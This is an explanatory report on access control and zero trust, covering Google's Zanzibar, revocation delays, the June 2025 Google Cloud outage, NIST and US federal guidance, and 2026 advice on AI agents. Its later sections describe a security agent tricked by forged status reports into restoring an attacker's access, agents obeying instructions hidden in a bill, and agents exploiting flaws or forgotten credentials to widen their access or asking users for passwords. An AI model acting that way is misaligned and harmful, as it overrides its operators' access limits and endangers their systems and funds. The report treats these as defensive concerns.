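*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) reports measurements from the system Google uses to decide whether a user may open or change something in Drive, Photos, Calendar, YouTube and hundreds of its other services. The system handles millions of checks a second.

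Zanzibar stores permissions as short records called relation tuples, each of which links an object, a relation and a user or group. If Ana's company used the same format, two of its records might be:

```
bill:118#viewer@group:accounts#member
group:accounts#member@ana
```

The upper line makes every member of the accounts group a viewer of bill 118, and the lower one makes Ana a member of that group. When an application checks whether Ana may view the bill, Zanzibar looks for a record that names her as a viewer. It finds only the group, so it looks up whether she is a member. Each application can also set general rules, such as letting everyone who may edit a document view it, or giving a document the same viewers as its folder.

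Groups can contain other groups, so one check may have to follow a long chain. For deeply nested groups, Zanzibar uses an index that lists the groups each user belongs to directly and all the groups nested inside a given group. A user is a member of the given group if the two lists have a group in common. The index typically responds in under 0.15 ms, but a single membership change can require tens of thousands of index updates.

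When Pang and colleagues wrote the paper, Zanzibar held more than two trillion tuples and ran on more than 10,000 servers, with a full copy of the data in each of more than 30 locations. Over a week in December 2018, it handled up to 4.2 million checks a second. The latency of ordinary checks during that week peaked at these values:

| Share of checks | Answered within about |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 ms |
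| 95% | 11 ms |
| 99% | 20 ms |
| 99.9% | 93 ms |

If slow checks occur independently, about 18% of clicks that require 20 such checks in a row would include at least one slower than 20 ms, and 2% would include at least one slower than 93 ms. Search is harder because an application may have to check hundreds of documents before showing one page of results. With 100 checks, 63% of searches would include at least one slower than 20 ms.

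To reduce these delays, Zanzibar sends a second copy of a database request if the first is taking too long, and uses whichever answer arrives sooner. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of being slow, both would be slow once in 10,000 requests. Zanzibar doesn't duplicate the checks that its servers pass to one another. Some of those are slow because they involve more work, and doing that work twice would make the delays worse.

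A cache may not answer 95% of checks, though. The paper reports that when one Zanzibar server passes a check to another, the receiving server's cache has the answer only about 10% of the time. Those caches exist mainly to stop popular groups from overloading the database, so a cache beside the payments service might do better. But at a 10% hit rate, Ana's 20 calls would still add about 90 ms.

### The "new enemy" problem

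Copying permissions to 30 locations keeps checks fast, but the copies can be a few seconds old. Suppose Ana's company keeps suppliers' bank details in a shared document that the trainee can read. At 10:00:00 Ana removes his access. At 10:00:05 a colleague adds a new supplier's account number, and at 10:00:07 the trainee opens the document. The nearest server's copy of the permissions dates from 9:59:58 and still lists him, so he sees the new number.

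Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. It can also arise when a server applies two permission changes in the wrong order. Suppose Ana removes the trainee's access to a folder, and a colleague then moves documents into the folder, where they inherit its permissions. If a server applies the move before the removal, the trainee can read the documents.

Always using the newest permissions would prevent both errors, but servers around the world would have to consult one another before answering. Zanzibar instead gives applications a consistency token, called a zookie, which records a time. In the case of the bank details, it works like this:

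1. When the colleague saves her change, the document application asks Zanzibar whether she may edit. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns "yes" with a zookie for 10:00:05.
2. The application stores the zookie with the new version of the document.
3. When the trainee opens the document, the application sends the zookie along with its question. Zanzibar must now use permissions at least as recent as 10:00:05. The local copy is too old, so it fetches newer data, finds that Ana has removed him, and refuses.

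This requires the timestamps to be in the right order. Google's Spanner database guarantees that if one change leads to another, the earlier change gets the earlier timestamp, even if people make the changes on different continents. Ana's removal therefore has an earlier timestamp than the edit, and any check that uses permissions from the time of the edit or later will reflect the removal.

Most checks remain fast because most content is not new. If a zookie is more than ten seconds old, the nearest copy of the data has usually caught up. Checks with zookies that old were about a hundred times as common as checks with newer ones.

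A zookie protects only what people add after the removal. The trainee might still open the previous version for a few seconds, but he could have read that version before Ana removed him. But money can leave the account even if nobody has changed a document, so the payments service should request a check against the latest permissions, as Google's applications do before an edit, and accept the longer wait.

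### How long a revoked caller keeps its access

An ordinary cache has no such token. Suppose the payments proxy keeps each "allow" for five minutes, and an attacker takes over the invoices service. Administrators revoke the service's access just after the proxy has saved an "allow". At two calls a second, the attacker can still make 600 calls in the 300 seconds before it expires. If the saved answer covers any payment up to Ana's limit of 10,000 dollars, the attacker could move 6 million dollars. A ten-second cache would allow only 20 calls, but the proxy would have to query the engine up to 30 times as often.

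Shortening a credential's lifetime also gives an attacker less time to use it but sends more renewal requests to the issuer. When the company stops renewing an attacker's credential, the attacker can keep using it until it expires. At two calls a second, a new one-hour certificate allows 7,200 calls, and a new five-minute token allows 600. For 10,000 programs, hourly renewal sends the issuer about three requests a second, while renewal every five minutes sends about 33.

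With pushed revocation, the system that withdraws access immediately notifies the services that rely on it, so credentials can last longer. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines a standard way to send these messages, including between companies. For example, if Ana's sign-in provider ends her session, it can notify the company that runs her accounting software.

But a service that receives no messages can't determine whether permissions are unchanged or messages have stopped arriving. Each message in Zanzibar's feed of permission changes includes a time up to which the list of changes is complete, so a subscriber can calculate how far behind it is and resume from that point after a fault.

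A company can also send the rules themselves to every proxy or service, which then decides on each request without a network call. In Mostafaei and Van Liempd's system, the library inside each service keeps a connection open to an agent on its machine. The agent sends numbered versions of the rules, and the library acknowledges each one. Cilium's proxy keeps checking requests until the library has confirmed that its rules are in place. If the library can't match a caller's address to an identity, it refuses the request.

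Decisions made this way are out of date only while a new version of the rules and data is on its way. However, every copy needs room to store them. A list of clerks and their payment limits would fit in any proxy, but Zanzibar's tuples take up close to 100 terabytes.

A company can check some requests more strictly than others. Ana's company could let services reuse an authorization decision for five minutes when they look up a supplier's address, but require a fresh check to pay 42,000 dollars. If a person had to approve every payment instead, the wait would be far longer, and approvers who see too many requests may stop reading them.

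### When the decision service fails

A service fails closed if it refuses requests when it can't get a decision, and fails open if it lets them through. A service that fails closed can't be more reliable than the service that makes its decisions. A decision service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, while one that works 99.999% of the time is down for about 26 seconds.

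Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar's availability stayed above 99.999% for three years. To measure this, Google replayed a sample of real requests and counted an ordinary check as successful if the answer came within five seconds. A check could therefore delay an application by almost five seconds and still count as successful.

If a service fails open, meaning it allows requests when it can't reach the decision service, an attacker may be able to remove the check by blocking the decision service. NIST's 2020 guidance warns that attackers may do this deliberately. A service can also keep using its last saved decisions for a while, which keeps it available but lets revoked callers keep their access for longer.

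Whether a service should allow or refuse requests when a check stops working depends on what the check prevents. If the check limits how many reports Ana may print, letting her print does little harm. If it controls payments, the service should probably refuse them, because leaving bills unpaid for a few hours is less harmful than letting anyone pay themselves during that time.

### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

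Ventrata's status page *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full Google's incident report on an outage that disrupted Ventrata's online checkout. Google's Service Control is part of the system that checks whether each request a program sends to a Google Cloud API is authorized and within the customer's usage quota.

On 29 May, Google added a quota check to Service Control. Engineers released it one region at a time, but the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, so the release never tested it. The code had no proper error handling, and engineers had not put it behind a switch that would let them turn it on gradually.

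At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), which includes Google's preliminary account, attributes the policy to an automated quota update. The database copied the policy around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region when it read the blank fields, and it crashed again each time it restarted. Requests to Google Cloud and Google Workspace began to fail.

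Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished turning off the faulty check within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large us-central1 region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google should have programmed them to wait for random and increasing intervals before trying again, but had not. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, and ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports knock-on effects until after 6 pm. Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page.

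Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that requests can still get through when one check breaks. Failing open is easy to defend for quotas, because at worst some customers use too much for a few hours. Google's report doesn't say whether authorization checks would also fail open.

Google also promised to roll out policy data in stages, with time to catch errors, which would have limited this outage. But if revocations go through the same stages, a revoked caller will keep access longer in the regions updated last. To avoid that delay, Google would need a faster route for revocations, and a mistake on that route could again reach every region within seconds.

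Other Google services that check requests have caused similar trouble. In May 2021, a fault in internal access lists locked out some of Google's own service accounts and caused intermittent errors for 10 hours and 45 minutes, according to *Google Cloud CRITICAL* (2021), a copy of another Google incident report. In February 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filter for all Gemini models, and customers saw errors for nearly two hours (Google Cloud, 2026).

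The June 2025 outage also spread to Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. SiliconANGLE (2025) linked Cloudflare's failures to Google that day, although it blamed Google's identity system rather than the quota check. Hartman and Desai (2025) report in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* that an outside cloud provider hosted part of a storage system that many Cloudflare products relied on. Cloudflare had dropped another storage provider earlier that year to simplify the system, and it says in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025) that it knew this increased the risk.

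One of those products, Access, does much the same job as BeyondCorp's proxy. During the outage of 2 hours and 28 minutes, Access couldn't read its rules or users' identities from the storage system, so it failed closed and every login based on a user's identity failed. Logins that used mutual TLS certificates or service tokens still worked.

Cloudflare made the opposite choice for Turnstile, its test for whether a website visitor is human. Engineers used an emergency switch to stop the failing calls from blocking visitors. While the switch was on, someone could use the same valid token more than once, which Turnstile normally prevents.

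Cloudflare also had an emergency override for WARP, the program that connects employees' devices to its network. It was supposed to let administrators disconnect those devices during a fault, but Hartman and Desai report that it didn't work because it needed the same storage system.

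## NIST's definition of zero trust, 2020 to 2025

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose et al., August 2020) gives two different answers to how often a system must check its callers to count as zero trust. Its definition calls for "least privilege per-request access decisions", but one of its basic principles is to grant access for a whole session.

Rose and colleagues wrote the definition partly because buyers and sellers had no common vocabulary, and their 2020 document was a first attempt at neutral terms. Federal agencies struggled to write purchasing requirements because every vendor described zero trust differently. Rose and colleagues also invited vendors to present their products and concluded that the technology was not mature enough for widespread adoption. No vendor sold a complete system, and products often worked together only through interfaces that one company controlled and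 could change.

### The seven tenets

Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets, two of which cover what the company has to protect. Under one, every data source and computing service counts as a resource, including the payments service, the office printers and possibly Ana's phone, if it can reach the company's systems. Under the other, all communication has to be secure wherever it takes place, so the hijacked printer machine gains nothing from its internal address.

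Three tenets deal with access decisions. The company evaluates a caller before granting access, and grants only what the task needs. Its policy accounts for changing conditions, such as the software on the caller's machine, the time of day, the caller's past behaviour or reports of an attack in progress. Network location can be one of these conditions, as long as it is not enough by itself to gain access. The company also keeps reassessing callers after granting access.

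The last two tenets are about gathering information. The company monitors the state of its machines, much as Google's device inventory does, and may give less access to a machine with a known flaw. It also collects as much data as it can about its machines, network traffic and access requests, and uses the data to improve its rules.

Rose and colleagues describe the tenets as an ideal that an organization may not fully reach. The tenets apply to work inside a company or with its partners, but not to anonymous visitors to a public website, since the company can't control the visitors' computers.

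### Per request or per session

One of NIST's tenets is that access is granted "per-session", which makes a large difference for a caller that runs all day. Suppose the invoices service connects to payments at 8:00 and keeps the connection open until evening, and an attacker takes over invoices at 11:00. A company that decides on each request can refuse the attacker's first suspicious payment, but if it decides once per session, the 8:00 approval could cover everything the attacker does until evening. The evaluation behind that approval may be even older, because the tenet requires only that it happened "sometime recently".

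The tenet on reassessing callers narrows this gap. It suggests checking a caller again after a set time, or when the caller asks for a new resource, modifies a resource or behaves unusually. A payment adds a record and changes a balance, so Ana's company could treat every payment as a modification and check it separately. But these triggers are only examples, and each organization chooses its own by balancing security against availability, usability and cost. A company could therefore claim to follow the tenets whether it checks every payment or rechecks invoices every few hours.

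### The engine, the administrator and the enforcement point

NIST's model divides the policy decision point into a policy engine, which decides, and a policy administrator, which carries out the decision. When invoices wants to reach payments, the model works like this:

1. The policy enforcement point in front of payments receives the request and passes it to the policy administrator.
2. The administrator forwards it to the policy engine, which allows or denies it and logs the decision.
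3. If the engine allows it, the administrator configures the enforcement point to open a path to payments. It may also create a credential that works only for this session.
4. Invoices and payments exchange data over the path. The enforcement point monitors the connection, and the administrator can order it to close the path at any time.

The components that make and apply decisions communicate over the control plane, while the invoices and payments services exchange data over the data plane. The two planes have to be logically separate so that an attacker who controls the invoices service can't send messages directly to the policy engine. Only the enforcement point communicates on both planes.

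In this model, one approval opens a path that can carry many requests, so the model fits NIST's per-session tenet better than its per-request definition. If every payment needs its own decision, the enforcement point has to read each request on the open path, as a layer 7 proxy does in a service mesh.

### One request, four ways to judge it

The policy engine decides using what Rose and colleagues call a trust algorithm. The algorithm draws on the request itself, records about the caller, the known and observed state of the caller's machine, the minimum requirements for the resource, and reports of current attacks.

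A criteria-based algorithm allows a request only if it meets every condition on a list. A score-based algorithm gives points for each piece of evidence and allows the request if the total exceeds a threshold. Either kind can be singular, judging each request separately, or contextual, also considering the caller's recent history.

Suppose the invoices service sends the payments service a request at 3 a.m. to pay the paper supplier 4,200 dollars on Ana's behalf. The invoices certificate is valid, Ana may approve the amount and the supplier is known. But the machine has missed a routine patch, and this is the 120th payment in a day, when the usual number is about 25. The company's scoring system gives 40 points for the certificate, 30 for Ana's authority, 20 for a fully patched machine and 10 for a known supplier. A request needs more than 75 points, and the contextual version of the system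 subtracts 30 for unusual behaviour.

| | Singular | Contextual |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria-based | Refuses, because the machine lacks a patch | Refuses, because of the patch and a limit of 50 payments a day |
| Score-based | Allows, with 80 points | Refuses, with 50 points |

Once someone installs the patch, both singular algorithms will allow the payment and the next hundred like it, but both contextual algorithms will still refuse. Rose and colleagues give a similar example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. A contextual algorithm might raise an alert if that number suddenly passed 100.

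NIST prefers algorithms that are both contextual and score-based, because a score adapts to new conditions faster than rules that administrators have to edit. A score can also allow partial access, such as permission to read a file but not change it. But strong evidence on one criterion can hide a failure on another. Under the company's point system, a payment to an unknown supplier from a fully patched machine would score 90 and go through. The company would do better to require a known supplier regardless of score, and use the score for less decisive evidence, such as the time of day.

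To use a caller's history in its decisions, the policy engine has to store information about every caller, and the enforcement points have to report what each caller does. If a proxy answers from its cache without reporting the request, the engine's count of requests will be too low. Companies also need time to tune the rules, because early versions will refuse requests they should allow.

Rose and colleagues write that a contextual algorithm can help even against an attacker who stays close to normal behaviour. But their examples are easier to detect, such as access to far more records than usual or a login in the middle of the night from an unfamiliar place. An attacker who made one payment of 4,200 dollars a day during office hours would look much like Ana.

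### Perimeters inside a zero trust network

Everything behind an enforcement point is an implicit trust zone, like the boarding area past security in NIST's airport comparison. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of zero trust still describe it in relation to perimeters, even when they stress removing the large outer one. Their own document does this too. One of its three main approaches, microsegmentation, puts a gateway in front of each resource or small group of resources. Another, the software-defined perimeter, opens a network path to a resource only after the policy engine has approved it. The third, enhanced identity governance, bases its rules mainly on the requester's identity. It may let any device join the network, which also lets an attacker explore the network or flood it with traffic.

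The size of the zone depends on where the company puts its gateways. Old software sometimes can't have its own gateway, so NIST allows an "enclave" in which one gateway protects a whole data centre or private cloud. Suppose Ana's company puts invoices, payments and the reporting tool in one enclave. The gateway checks Ana when she comes in, but a call from reporting to payments doesn't pass through it, because both are inside the enclave. If nothing else checks that call, an attacker who takes over reporting can do what the hijacked printer machine did on the old network. A separate gateway for payments would prevent this.

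### Software that administers the rules

A system that sends every request through a policy engine makes the engine and the policy administrator valuable targets. An employee who can edit the rules can give anyone access to payments, by mistake or on purpose, and an attacker who controls the policy administrator can allow connections that the engine would have refused. Even reading the rules helps an attacker, because they show which accounts are worth stealing. Rose and colleagues recommend logging and auditing every configuration change and restricting access to the stored rules.

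Some of these administrators were already programs in 2020. Near the end of the document's chapter on threats, Rose and colleagues discuss artificial intelligence and other software agents that manage security, sometimes in place of a person. Such an agent might read alerts from the network and change access rules in response. Rose and colleagues call how these agents should authenticate themselves "an open issue". They assume that most will authenticate in some way when they call other software, but don't specify a method.

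NIST's "Zero Trust Architecture" (2020) identifies mistakes as the biggest risk of using automated agents to configure and enforce security policy. An agent may treat harmless activity as an attack and lock people out, or treat an attack as normal and do nothing. Regularly reviewing the agent's decisions and retuning it can reduce both kinds of error.

The passage also warns that an attacker may "induce or coerce" the agent to do something the attacker has no authority to do. Suppose Ana's company has an agent that restores access when it decides that a security alert was false. After a break-in, the company cuts off the reporting tool. The attacker who controls the tool sends the agent a series of convincing status reports, and the agent changes the rules so that the tool can call payments again. The agent used its own credentials and made a kind of change it is allowed to make, so every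 enforcement point then applies the rule the attacker wanted.

This is the confused deputy problem, although Rose and colleagues don't use the name. The damage is greater than when the trainee tricked the invoices service into making a single payment, because this attacker changes how the system authorizes later requests. The passage adds that an agent may face a weaker identity check than a human administrator, such as an API key instead of a password and a second factor, and that an attacker might steal its credentials and impersonate it. Better authentication would help against stolen credentials but not against someone who tricks the genuine agent, and the passage offers no specific remedy for such trickery. The logs and audits that Rose and colleagues recommend elsewhere could at least reveal the change afterwards.

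The passage covers only agents that run the security system. An agent that pays invoices would be a subject in NIST's model, like any other program that requests access. NIST began work on agents of that kind in 2026.

### Zero trust between services

Most of the 2020 document's examples start with an employee and a device. *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) applies that document's principles to applications built from many small services. Butcher worked for Tetrate, a service mesh company, and the model assumes a service mesh with sidecar proxies. The proxies are the enforcement points, and the mesh's control plane distributes the rules to them.

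Chandramouli and Butcher require encryption between services, and authentication and authorization of both the calling service and the user. They settle much of the conflict between requests and sessions by having services authenticate once per connection while the proxies authorize each request. They write that services would ideally authenticate each other on every request, but that this would be "highly disruptive" to response times.

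A limit on how long a connection may last keeps the proof of identity recent. The limit is usually the lifetime of the service's certificate, but it can be as short as 15 to 30 minutes. If the company stops issuing certificates to the invoices service, the limit determines how soon that service has to present a certificate again. A hijacked service will still pass the certificate check if nobody has noticed the hijacking, so only the check on each request can stop its payments.

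The user half of the model assumes that "all application requests are triggered by user actions". The monthly rent payment doesn't fit this assumption, and the model has no separate rule for a service that starts work on a schedule or in response to another program.

Chandramouli and Butcher also keep the firewall. They argue that a company can't yet rely on identity alone, partly because regulations and payment card standards still require network rules, and partly because location remains useful for judging risk. They recommend fairly stable network rules that let groups of machines communicate, with more specific identity rules on top. A firewall might let the invoices machines reach the payments machines on one port, while the proxy lets only the invoices service submit a payment there. If programs move to other machines, the identity rule stays the same. They say the combination is more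 secure than either kind of rule alone, but give no measurements.

Large companies run several groups of machines, often in different clouds. Chandramouli and Butcher advise giving each group its own mesh control plane, so that one failure doesn't stop them all, and using a central control plane to send every group the same rules. A faulty rule from the central control plane could still reach every group, as the blank policy did at Google Cloud.

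They also describe what a company can do if it doesn't know which of its services need to call one another. The mesh can record the calls that services make today, and administrators can write rules that allow those calls and block the rest. Google similarly sampled its traffic before moving laptops to the new network. But zero trust assumes that an attacker may already be inside. If an attacker is using the reporting tool to call payments during the recording, those calls will be recorded too, and the company could write a rule that allows them, so someone has to check what each call is for before approving it.

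### Nineteen systems in a laboratory

NIST next tried to show companies how to build such systems from products they could buy. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 example systems that NIST and 24 technology companies built in labs. According to Help Net Security's *19 ways to build zero trust*, the work took four years and covered situations such as branch offices, mixtures of cloud and company-owned systems, and public Wi-Fi in coffee shops.

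The first systems relied mainly on identity, and later ones added microsegmentation, software-defined perimeters and cloud services that combine networking with security checks. In the systems listed in NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture Project documentation*, the policy engine, a single component in the 2020 model, is often several products. In one system, two Microsoft products and two Forescout products served as policy engines. A company that copies this design has to keep the rules consistent across all four.

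NIST organized its demonstrations into eight groups. Four cover access by users with an identity from the company, from a partner or from elsewhere, and by guests with no identity. Three cover discovering what is on the network, changes in confidence in a caller, and protecting individual pieces of data. The remaining group covers interactions between services, such as a call from invoices to payments. One system used Amazon VPC Lattice, which controls connections between services in Amazon's cloud, as one of its policy engines. Istio, Linkerd and Open Policy Agent aren't among the policy engines, although the 2023 model depends on a service mesh.

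The 19 systems are evidence that products from different vendors can work together, which was in serious doubt in 2020. They are weaker evidence of security, because a laboratory has no employees trying to get around the rules and no attackers who can work for months. Many of the guide's co-authors worked for companies whose products it features.

NIST's *Architecture and Builds* describes zero trust architecture as a set of concepts and principles rather than technical specifications "that can be complied with", so a company can't pass or fail against the guide. It also says that no single way of adopting zero trust architecture is best for everyone. NIST presents the guide as voluntary but notes that some organizations have to use a zero trust architecture, as US federal agencies have had to since the government began setting requirements in 2021.

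## Government mandates and their treatment of software identities, 2021 to 2026

Executive Order 14028 requires US federal agencies to adopt zero trust. President Biden signed it on 12 May 2021, months after the SolarWinds attack came to light. The order gave each agency head 60 days to write a plan for a zero trust architecture, including a schedule and any of NIST's recommended steps that applied. It also gave agencies 180 days to encrypt their data and adopt multi-factor authentication.

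The order defines zero trust as removing implicit trust in "any one element, node, or service", so in principle it covers software. But its plain-language explanation is about employees, who get "full access but only to the bare minimum they need to perform their jobs". That minimum is easier to work out for Ana, who has a job, than for the invoices service, which calls payments for many clerks and sometimes without acting for anyone.

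### Exact rules for logins, general ones for software

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies manage their computer systems, set specific goals for carrying out the order in its January 2022 memorandum M-22-09. Agencies had until the end of September 2024 to meet them.

The goals for employees' logins are specific. Agencies must use multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, in which an attacker lures someone to a fake login page. Codes sent by text message, one-time codes from an app and push notifications don't qualify, because an attacker can trick an employee into passing on a code or approving a login. Ana's password and phone code would therefore fail. Smart cards and security keys qualify because their cryptographic response works only for the genuine site. Agencies must also enforce the login at each application instead of at the network's edge,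 and consider at least one fact about the user's device before granting access.

M-22-09 requires all web and API traffic, including calls between programs, to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP. Ordinary HTTPS doesn't prove to the payments service that its caller is the invoices service, so the hijacked printer machine could send its fraudulent request while complying with the rule. Mutual TLS would stop the request, but OMB set no deadline for adopting it or for giving programs their own identities.

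OMB had already written a rule for software identities in May 2019. Memorandum M-19-17 requires agencies to manage the identities of devices, non-person entities and automated technologies such as artificial intelligence. These identities must be "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed across the agency", and agencies must have a way to revoke their credentials. If Ana's company were an agency, its logs would have to show whether Ana or an AI agent had approved a bill. But M-19-17 doesn't specify what kind of credential the agent should have or how long it may last, so an agency could give its agent a password that never expires and still argue that it manages the agent's identity consistently.

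OMB probably found it easier to write exact requirements for people than for software because federal employees had been getting standard smart cards since the 2000s. No comparable credential covered all government software, and many older programs couldn't have used one.

### The Pentagon, CISA and Britain

The Department of Defense came closer to setting a precise requirement for software. Its zero trust strategy, released in November 2022, divides the work into 152 activities. Every part of the department must complete 91 of them, the "target level", by the end of September 2027. The other 61 make up an advanced level with a later deadline.

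One target activity requires the department's organizations to issue certificates to the devices they manage and to register other non-person entities that can use certificates. An auditor could check whether the invoices service has a certificate, much as they could check whether Ana has a smart card. But the activity exempts software that can't use certificates, and a certificate doesn't determine what the invoices service may ask the payments service to do.

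In April 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies defend their networks, published version 2.0 of its *Zero Trust Maturity Model*. The model describes four stages, from "traditional" to "optimal", and sets no deadlines of its own. CISA's definition of an identity includes non-person entities, and at the optimal stage an agency grants just enough access, just in time, for each action. But the authentication stages are mostly about multi-factor login. A program can't touch a security key, so an agency has to work out for itself what the equivalent stage would be.

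Britain's National Cyber Security Centre treated software more evenly in its zero trust design principles of 2021. One of the eight principles is to know "user, service and device identities", and the guidance advises giving each service a unique identity and the fewest privileges it needs. The principles are recommendations to organizations and set no deadline.

### What had changed by 2026, and how far agencies had got

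President Trump's cybersecurity order of June 2025 amended other orders but left the 2021 zero trust requirements in place. In January 2026 OMB withdrew a separate requirement, which had grown out of the 2021 order, that software suppliers attest to following secure development practices. Each agency now decides what to ask of its suppliers. Larry Kovalsky of the security vendor Netskope, writing after May 2026, still treats both the 2021 order and M-22-09 as requirements agencies must meet.

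There is little independent evidence of progress, especially for software. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in April 2024 that CISA, NIST and OMB had completed 49 of the 2021 order's 55 leadership and oversight requirements. Many of these requirements involved issuing guidance or setting up processes, so the figure doesn't show how many agencies check calls between their services.

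In a May 2026 survey of 275 federal technology and security leaders, 11% said their agency had fully integrated AI into its zero trust architecture, and 24% reported high or complete visibility into AI systems' calls to other software, according to Kovalsky. His employer, which sells products in this field, paid for the survey, and the answers are the leaders' own estimates.

### NIST's questions about agents, February 2026

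NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems with technology companies, published its concept paper on agents in February 2026. Booth and colleagues asked how zero trust and least privilege might apply to agents, and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task. A fixed identity would let the company easily find everything the invoices agent has ever done, while a new identity for each task could let it cut off a run that had gone wrong without stopping the others.

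They also asked what should happen when an agent combines information. Suppose the trainee may read travel bills and the office calendar. An agent with access to both might tell him that three directors have been visiting the same competitor, and so reveal a planned merger. He has permission to see every item the agent read, but perhaps not to learn the conclusion. A rule that checks each document separately wouldn't catch this.

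Booth and colleagues also asked how to keep tamper-proof records of an agent's actions and intentions, how to link those records to a person's approval, and how to limit the harm after a prompt injection succeeds. They planned to start with existing standards, including SPIFFE and NIST's own zero trust guidance.

The proposed project covers agents that an organization runs itself, for example to help with office work, security or software development. It initially excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, such as one the paper supplier might send to negotiate with Ana's company, though NIST might include them later.

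The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference talk notice *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE has since published a summary of the responses and now accepts comments continuously.

### An inventory of what agents can reach, May 2026

On 1 May 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies abroad published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Kovalsky calls it the first guidance these agencies wrote specifically for AI agents. He says its main instruction is to list exactly what an agent can reach before granting it access, and to update the list as the agent's connections change.

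He illustrates the danger with Drift, an AI sales chat agent that companies connected to their customer records. In August 2025 attackers stole its access tokens and used them to take data from more than 700 organizations. The tokens gave access to more than any one of Drift's tasks required, and few customers had reviewed that access since setting it up.

An agent's access can grow without anyone deciding to expand it. Suppose Ana's company connects its invoices agent to her mailbox in January, to a shared drive in March and to the payments service in June. Each connection solves a problem and is approved separately. By July, the agent can both read email from anyone who writes to Ana and move money, although nobody approved that combination. An inventory of everything the agent can reach would show the combination.

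According to Enterprise Security Tech, the agencies also recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and narrow privileges, and keeping a registry of active agents. The registry is partly a defence against "orphaned agents", which keep running without a clear owner. If Ana set up the invoices agent and then left the company, the agent might keep paying bills under permissions that nobody reviews. Apostolu, who works for the identity software vendor Okta, adds in *Agentic AI Raises the Stakes for Federal Identity Governance* that the guidance advises organizations to start with controlled deployments and limit access to sensitive resources.

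Agents that call other agents are harder to track. In *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, the authorization vendor Permit.io describes an agent that calls a second agent, which then calls a service. The service often receives only the second agent's credential, not the original user's request or limits. If the invoices agent passed a bill to a separate payment agent, the payments service might have no way to determine that Ana had approved only 4,200 dollars.

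CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, but it published this document as guidance, so Kovalsky overstates the inventory's force by calling it "a named federal security requirement". Agencies have stronger reasons to follow the guidance than a private company does, since the 2021 order and OMB's memoranda already apply to them, but the document doesn't set a deadline for finishing the inventory.

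### Five old mistakes, August 2026

NIST followed on 27 August with a post about how organizations were already deploying agents. NIST drew on the comments on the concept paper and concluded that many of the problems were decades old.

One of them is password sharing. People often give an agent their own credentials because that is the easiest way to get it working. If Ana does this, the company's records will attribute every payment the agent makes to her, including any that an attacker tricked it into making. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it.

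The strict login rules don't prevent this kind of sharing. Ana could sign in with a phishing-resistant security key, as M-22-09 requires, and then let an agent work in her open session. The agent could still follow instructions hidden in a bill and use all of her access to carry them out. NIST raises a similar objection to running an agent on a user's computer under that user's account, which many software developers do for convenience. It recommends confining such agents so that they can reach fewer files and programs.

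Static API keys and long-lived tokens are another old problem. An agent may run for only a few minutes, and NIST warns that organizations don't always realize its credentials should be just as short-lived. If the invoices agent pays a bill in four minutes using a key that lasts a year, a thief who steals the key could use it long after the agent has stopped.

Moving to modern tokens doesn't prevent excessive access, because an administrator can still attach overly broad permissions to a token. NIST notes that even organizations with zero trust systems often haven't implemented just-in-time access. Agents make leftover permissions more dangerous because they try many routes to a goal. An agent with tight limits might still exploit a flaw or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access.

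The fifth mistake is asking a person for approval too often. Attackers have broken into accounts by sending so many login prompts that the victim eventually accepted one. An agent that keeps asking for permission can similarly train its user to click "allow". Suppose Ana gets 60 requests a day and 59 are for routine lookups. She may approve the other one, a change to a supplier's bank account, without reading it. The company's records would then show that she consented to something she never considered. NIST also warns that an agent that can ask its user questions may ask for a password, and could then impersonate that user.

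These recommendations are easier for a company to apply to its own staff than to its customers. A shop can't control the software its customers use, and it may not be able to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password. NIST reports that work on giving such agents their own credentials, linked to the customer's identity, is still at an early stage.

### More exact rules for tokens, September 2026

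*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (NIST IR 8587) gives more precise advice for software. NIST (2026) announced the final version on 15 September. It covers the signed tokens that people use to log in to several applications and those that applications and automated services use (Help Net Security, *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, 2026).

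The advice is partly a response to an attack in which foreign hackers stole a Microsoft key for signing consumer tokens. They used it to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Microsoft's systems should have rejected tokens signed with a consumer key for those accounts, but accepted them because of a validation flaw.

A service should verify a token's signing key, issuer, audience and validity period before accepting it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. A service mesh proxy can already make these checks, but they don't stop a thief who has the company's signing key. The final guidance therefore recommends using a key for no more than 90 days in systems where a breach would do the most damage, and preferably for less than a year elsewhere. A stolen key could still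 work for most of those 90 days if nobody noticed the theft.

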